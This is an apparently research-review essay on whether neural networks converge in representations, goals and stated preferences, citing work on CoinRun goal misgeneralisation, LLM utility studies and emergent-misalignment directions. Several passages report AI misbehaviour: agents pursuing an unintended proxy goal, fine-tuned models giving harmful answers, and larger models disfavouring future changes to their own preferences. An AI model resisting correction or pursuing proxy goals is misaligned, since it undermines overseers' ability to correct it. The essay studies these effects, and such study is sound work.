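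Networks of different sizes cannot be matched on data, computation and performance at a single stopping point. After the same number of examples, a larger network has used more computation and will often perform better, so it may need fewer examples to reach the same performance. The experimenter should therefore save each network throughout training and compare networks at equal data, equal computation and equal performance on every task. If the effect of size disappeared at equal performance, larger networks might be more alike only because they had learned more. The experimenter should also report networks that fail a task as failures, because dropping them could leave an unusually similar group.

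The similarity measures should cover outputs, nearest neighbours and whole kernels, and use many more inputs than the layers have units. Each condition should have shuffled and untrained baselines.

If the multitask hypothesis is right, training on independent tasks should make representations more similar at every network size large enough to solve the tasks. Comparing equally simple networks of different sizes can help separate capacity from simplicity bias. Much of the effect of size on similarity should disappear in this comparison if simplicity bias causes it, and should remain if capacity does. Matching networks on simplicity after training gives weaker evidence than setting the bias beforehand, because a third property could affect both simplicity and similarity.

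Repeating the experiment with a second architecture would add the earlier test of coverage against averaging, this time with data and simplicity controlled.

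## Whether the pressures extend to goals and policies

The three hypotheses concern representations, so they do not by themselves imply that networks will have similar goals. Two systems can represent the world in the same way and use that knowledge for opposite purposes. For example, a chess program that plays to win and one that plays to lose both need to track which positions favour which side.

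Researchers often write a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes. The best policy gets the largest total reward. A user can set the goal from outside, or training can build one into the policy.

### The three pressures applied to goals

Training on many tasks may push networks towards a shared model of the environment while the goal remains a separate input. The theorem of Richens and colleagues defines broad competence as the ability to achieve whichever goal someone sets. Two agents with this ability must model the effects of actions in the same way, but the theorem does not determine what either would do without instructions. Training on more goals strengthens the pressure towards a common model and may leave agents less committed to any particular goal.

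Greater capacity can make networks with different objectives less alike, because it brings each network closer to the optimum of its own objective. Suppose two delivery robots face ten junctions, and one earns reward for speed and the other for saving fuel. The left road is faster and uses less fuel at six junctions, is faster but uses more fuel at two, and is slower but uses less fuel at two. If the robots' networks are too small to tell the junctions apart, each robot must turn the same way everywhere, and both do best by always turning left. With larger networks, the robots can choose separately at each junction, and they agree at only six of the ten. Huh and colleagues expected networks with different objectives to converge only if the objectives have similar optima, and the optima of different goals may not be similar.

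A bias towards simplicity could lead to the same goal in every training run, but that goal might be a proxy that only coincided with the intended goal during training. For example, if the prize in a game is always at the right-hand end of a level, "go right" is a shorter rule than "find the prize", so every network might converge on the wrong goal of going right.

### Several reward functions for one policy

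A hypothetical robot starts in the middle of a corridor. During training, a coin always lies at the right-hand end, and the robot learns to move right. If rewards count for slightly less the later they come, many reward functions make moving right the best policy, including the five below.

| Reward | Best move in training | Best move if the coin is at the left end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for touching the coin | Right | Left |
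| −1 for every step before touching the coin | Right | Left |
| 1 for reaching the right-hand end | Right | Right |
| 1 for each step right, −1 for each step left | Right | Right |
| 0 whatever happens | Either | Either |

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the ambiguity among them as a key difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that even unlimited data can leave several reward functions that fit equally well, and characterised how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data.

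Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, and let $\gamma$ be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose we add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. No choice of action can affect it, so the best policy stays the same wherever the coin lies. In contrast, an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the right-hand end will act differently once the coin moves.

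Varied environments can expose differences of this second kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions, with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They showed that observing an agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This suggests a version of the multitask hypothesis for goals, in which broader training narrows the possible goals only if it includes situations where rival goals would lead to different actions.

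### Learning the wrong goal in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level often ran past it to the end when the team moved it to random places. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Agents made this mistake less often when more of their training levels had randomly placed coins.

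An agent in CoinRun can hit the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than this baseline implied, which suggests that it attracted them slightly. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%, but this may only be because the first agent was better at avoiding hazards.

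A little variety in the coin's position was enough to correct the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere. The argument about reward ambiguity would predict this, because varying the position separated the coin from the end of the level.

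In CoinRun, agents trained by three separate teams all learned the same proxy, "go right", instead of the intended goal, "find the coin". This shows that networks can share a goal nobody intended, and it is not evidence that goals differ between runs. Simplicity bias might explain why the agents learned this proxy, but only if "go right" is simpler than "find the coin" by a measure chosen in advance.

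### The same accuracy with different rules

In other cases, training does not select the same rule each time. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 versions started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training data. On ordinary test questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

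The team then used a diagnostic test in which word overlap is misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such cases, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. McCoy and colleagues think that training has many equally attractive solutions, and that stronger built-in biases may be needed to make networks behave alike.

Later work linked this difference in behaviour to the networks' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of networks, one that used sentence structure and one that mostly compared the words. Other researchers had found that the groups occupy separate basins, which are regions of weights with low loss separated by a barrier of higher loss.

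In another experiment, error rates after fine-tuning varied more for a larger model than for a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. With noise from the limited test set removed, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. Fine-tuning the larger model was unstable, so some of this variation may come from failed runs rather than from differences between successful ones.

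These classifiers have a similar problem to the CoinRun agents, although they do not pursue goals as the agents do. Training determined how they should answer familiar questions, but not what rule they should follow on unfamiliar ones.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares Pythia transformers with Mamba and RWKV models, all trained from scratch on the same text. Larger models had more similar representations on the nearest-neighbour score, although the score takes the best match over layers, which favours deeper models. But when models with about 2.8 billion parameters had to retrieve a fact from a long passage, Pythia succeeded 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never. Across pairs from different families, models with more similar representations were not closer in ability. Similar representations did not ensure similar behaviour, as with the language models that agreed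 more before answering than while producing answers.

### Preferences that become more alike

The best-known evidence that goals might converge comes from stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required 23 language models to say which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The team presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order.

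They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Each utility varies randomly around an average, because a model does not always give the same answer. Let $d$ be the first outcome's average utility minus the second's, and let $V$ be the sum of the two variances. The model chooses the first outcome with probability $N(d/\sqrt{V})$, where $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

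More capable models had more similar utilities, as measured by the cosine similarity between their lists of 500 numbers. Among models with similar scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, utilities also differed less when the scores were high. The trend held across model families. More capable models also had more consistent preferences, and the largest had cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Linear functions of the models' activations predicted utilities more accurately in larger models, so the convergence may involve representations as well as answers.

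Greater consistency could produce some of the convergence by itself. Suppose all models have the same underlying preferences, but their measured utilities contain independent noise. If the noise has the same variance as the preferences, the correlation between two models is 0.5. If it has a tenth of that variance, the correlation is 0.91, although the preferences have not changed. Comparing each model with itself on repeated measurements would help correct for this.

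*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement about which sentences to pick from a text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, frontier models from rival companies, had an agreement score of 0.203, while GPT-4o scored 0.101 with itself when given the same request twice. Agreement rose with model size, but it rose more strongly with recency, from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. Newer models are generally more capable, but their developers may also use more similar data and methods, so capability may not explain the whole increase.

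*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. For ten types of question, the median rank correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.79. Most models favoured explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and all tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgments. For professional tasks from nine sectors, correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement or slight disagreement. With only nine sectors, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single pair.

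On the professional tasks, stronger models tended to resemble other strong models, and weaker models other weak ones. This differs from the Anna Karenina scenario, in which weak models have little in common. Preferences might change with capability rather than start out scattered and become more alike.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that highly capable models cluster around a single type of value profile, while smaller or older ones are spread across three. However, the capable models varied at least as much as the others in how extreme their profiles were, with distances from the human average ranging from 0.54 to 1.51, compared with 0.41 to 1.15 for the smaller or older models.

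### Shared post-training and changing answers

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from overlapping pre-training data, the general text that models first train on. But they list only chat and instruction-tuned models, so similar post-training, in which developers teach models how to respond to users, is another plausible explanation.

*Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models' values changed during post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers largely set those values. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers from popular datasets changed them little, because the answers in each pair expressed similar values. Pairs with a wider gap in values did change the models' values. If developers use similar example answers, their models could therefore acquire similar values, whatever their size.

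Wang and colleagues doubt that post-training is the full explanation. More capable models avoided tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more strongly, even though developers often reward models for doing such work. But human writing contains many complaints about tedious work, so shared pre-training text could explain this pattern. To separate the effects, researchers could compare models of several sizes before post-training, then give copies of each model different post-training.

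A second objection is that models' answers depend on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed stable when they changed the language, wording or option labels, or added an unrelated software task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

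When Trhlik and colleagues asked the same models to compare countries, context shifted all five in the same direction. Relative to its own average, each model favoured richer countries more when the question had no context, and poorer countries more when the task was to write a video script. Models can therefore seem alike on a single standard question partly because they react to it in the same way.

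Forcing a choice can also create the appearance of a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", and they chose one of these for 48% to 100% of questions about stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues partly allow for this by presenting each pair of options in both orders and averaging the results. They found that models often express indifference by always choosing the first option or always the second, and averaging turns this into an even split. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's inconsistent choices come from several different rankings rather than from noise around a single ranking.

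In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a stricter test of consistency. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it chose each version at least as often as every less attractive one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
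|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better when given time to reason, but the largest was less consistent than the medium-sized one. The test is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail, and two models can both pass without sharing values. Still, the result weakens the case that coherent goals emerge steadily as models get larger.

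A model may rank outcomes consistently and still not work towards the ones it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models perform a task better when success brings about an outcome they rank highly, and reports a gap between rankings and behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite another attempt to improve performance this way, which found no reliable effect.

### Similar directions behind emergent misalignment

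A model's preferences can be seen in its answers, but researchers have also looked for shared structure inside networks that behave badly. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop similar internal directions. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe it, the method uses differences in average activations to find a direction $v$ linked to misaligned answers. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8. A researcher can remove such a direction, scaled to length one, from an activation vector $h$ by computing

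$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v .$$

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that transferring one model's direction to models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. Because all of these models were fine-tuned from the same released network, the result shows that different data can change one network in similar ways, but not that separately trained networks converge on the same goal.

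*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a smaller analysis with the same limitation, examined three harmful fine-tunings of one Qwen model. It ranked their attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that gather information from other tokens, by their contribution to the behaviour. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version, and activations from one version could partly replace those from another.

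Li, Dai and colleagues tested more varied training data and found that the directions do not always match.

| Base model | Data used for the two versions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice; unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice; the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

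Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity of −0.04 is about what unrelated directions would have. Rewriting the same advice as code also lowered the similarity, which suggests that the direction partly reflects the format of the data.

The team then tried to correct the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. At least in this case, no single direction controlled bad behaviour in both models.

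The similar directions that do appear could arise without a shared goal. To predict human writing, a language model has to represent many kinds of people and purposes, including harmful ones. Fine-tuning may then make one of these more influential. Two networks could therefore represent the same range of goals but act on different ones.

### Whether intelligence constrains final goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could, with some caveats, be combined with almost any final goal. The opposing view is that sufficiently capable systems would come to share values.

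One argument for shared values is that some goals may be mistaken in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Many people find this irrational even if he plans perfectly. If there are facts about what is worth pursuing, and a good enough reasoner would both discover them and act on them, capable systems might converge on values as they do on correct arithmetic.

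Defenders of orthogonality can accept that such facts exist but deny that knowing them must change what an agent does. The man might understand every argument about Tuesdays and still not care. GreaterWrong's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to choose effective means, and the man may have plenty of that. Someone who also counts good judgment about ends as intelligence can accept Bostrom's thesis and still expect wise systems to share values. The main disagreement is then whether getting better at reasoning about means would also bring good judgment about ends.

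Mazeika and colleagues offer a different reason to expect shared values, based on training rather than moral truth. If larger models converge in how they describe the world because they learn from overlapping data, they may also converge in how they evaluate it. The shared values would then depend on the data, and training on different text could produce different values.

Their own attempt to change a model's preferences gives some support to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. An additional penalty kept its activations on ordinary text close to the original ones and preserved its performance. Preferences can therefore change without a large change in ability, although the experiment covers only a small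 part of the range of goals in the thesis.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often training produces them. Finding that today's models have similar values would not refute it, since the similarity might exist only because developers train them in similar ways. A highly intelligent system with a bizarre goal could also be possible without ordinary training being likely to create one.

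### Shared means and different ends

Agents with different final goals may behave alike much of the time. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Money, for example, helps with many projects, so two people may both seek it while planning to spend it on opposite causes.

Suppose each agent wants one of 100 prizes, chosen at random, and must first pick one of two doors. The left door leads to 99 of the prizes and the right door to one. Two agents want the same prize only 1% of the time, but they choose the same door 98% of the time. An observer who saw only the first move could easily mistake the shared choice of door for a shared goal. Greater capability could make such agreement more common, because a better planner is more likely to notice which door leads to its prize.

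Some of the convergence in stated preferences might be of this kind, since Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes such as receiving $500,000 and becoming a senior executive. The team also tested 20 simple situations in which an early state, such as working hard, makes a later one, such as promotion, more likely. In larger models, the utility of the early states was closer to what their likely consequences would justify. The fit was much worse when the team replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

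Larger models were also less favourable to future changes in their own preferences. Instrumental convergence could explain this, because an agent usually achieves less of its current goal if it later adopts a different one. But the models' preference for non-coercive power did not change with scale, and larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force.

These are still answers to hypothetical questions, and models might have learned from human writing that money is desirable and that losing one's values is bad. For a more direct test, an experimenter could tell a model that money can no longer buy anything that helps with its assigned goal, then check whether it stops trying to get money. If it did, money was a means to that goal. If it kept trying, the experimenter would still need to find out whether money had become an end in itself or the model was repeating a habit from training.
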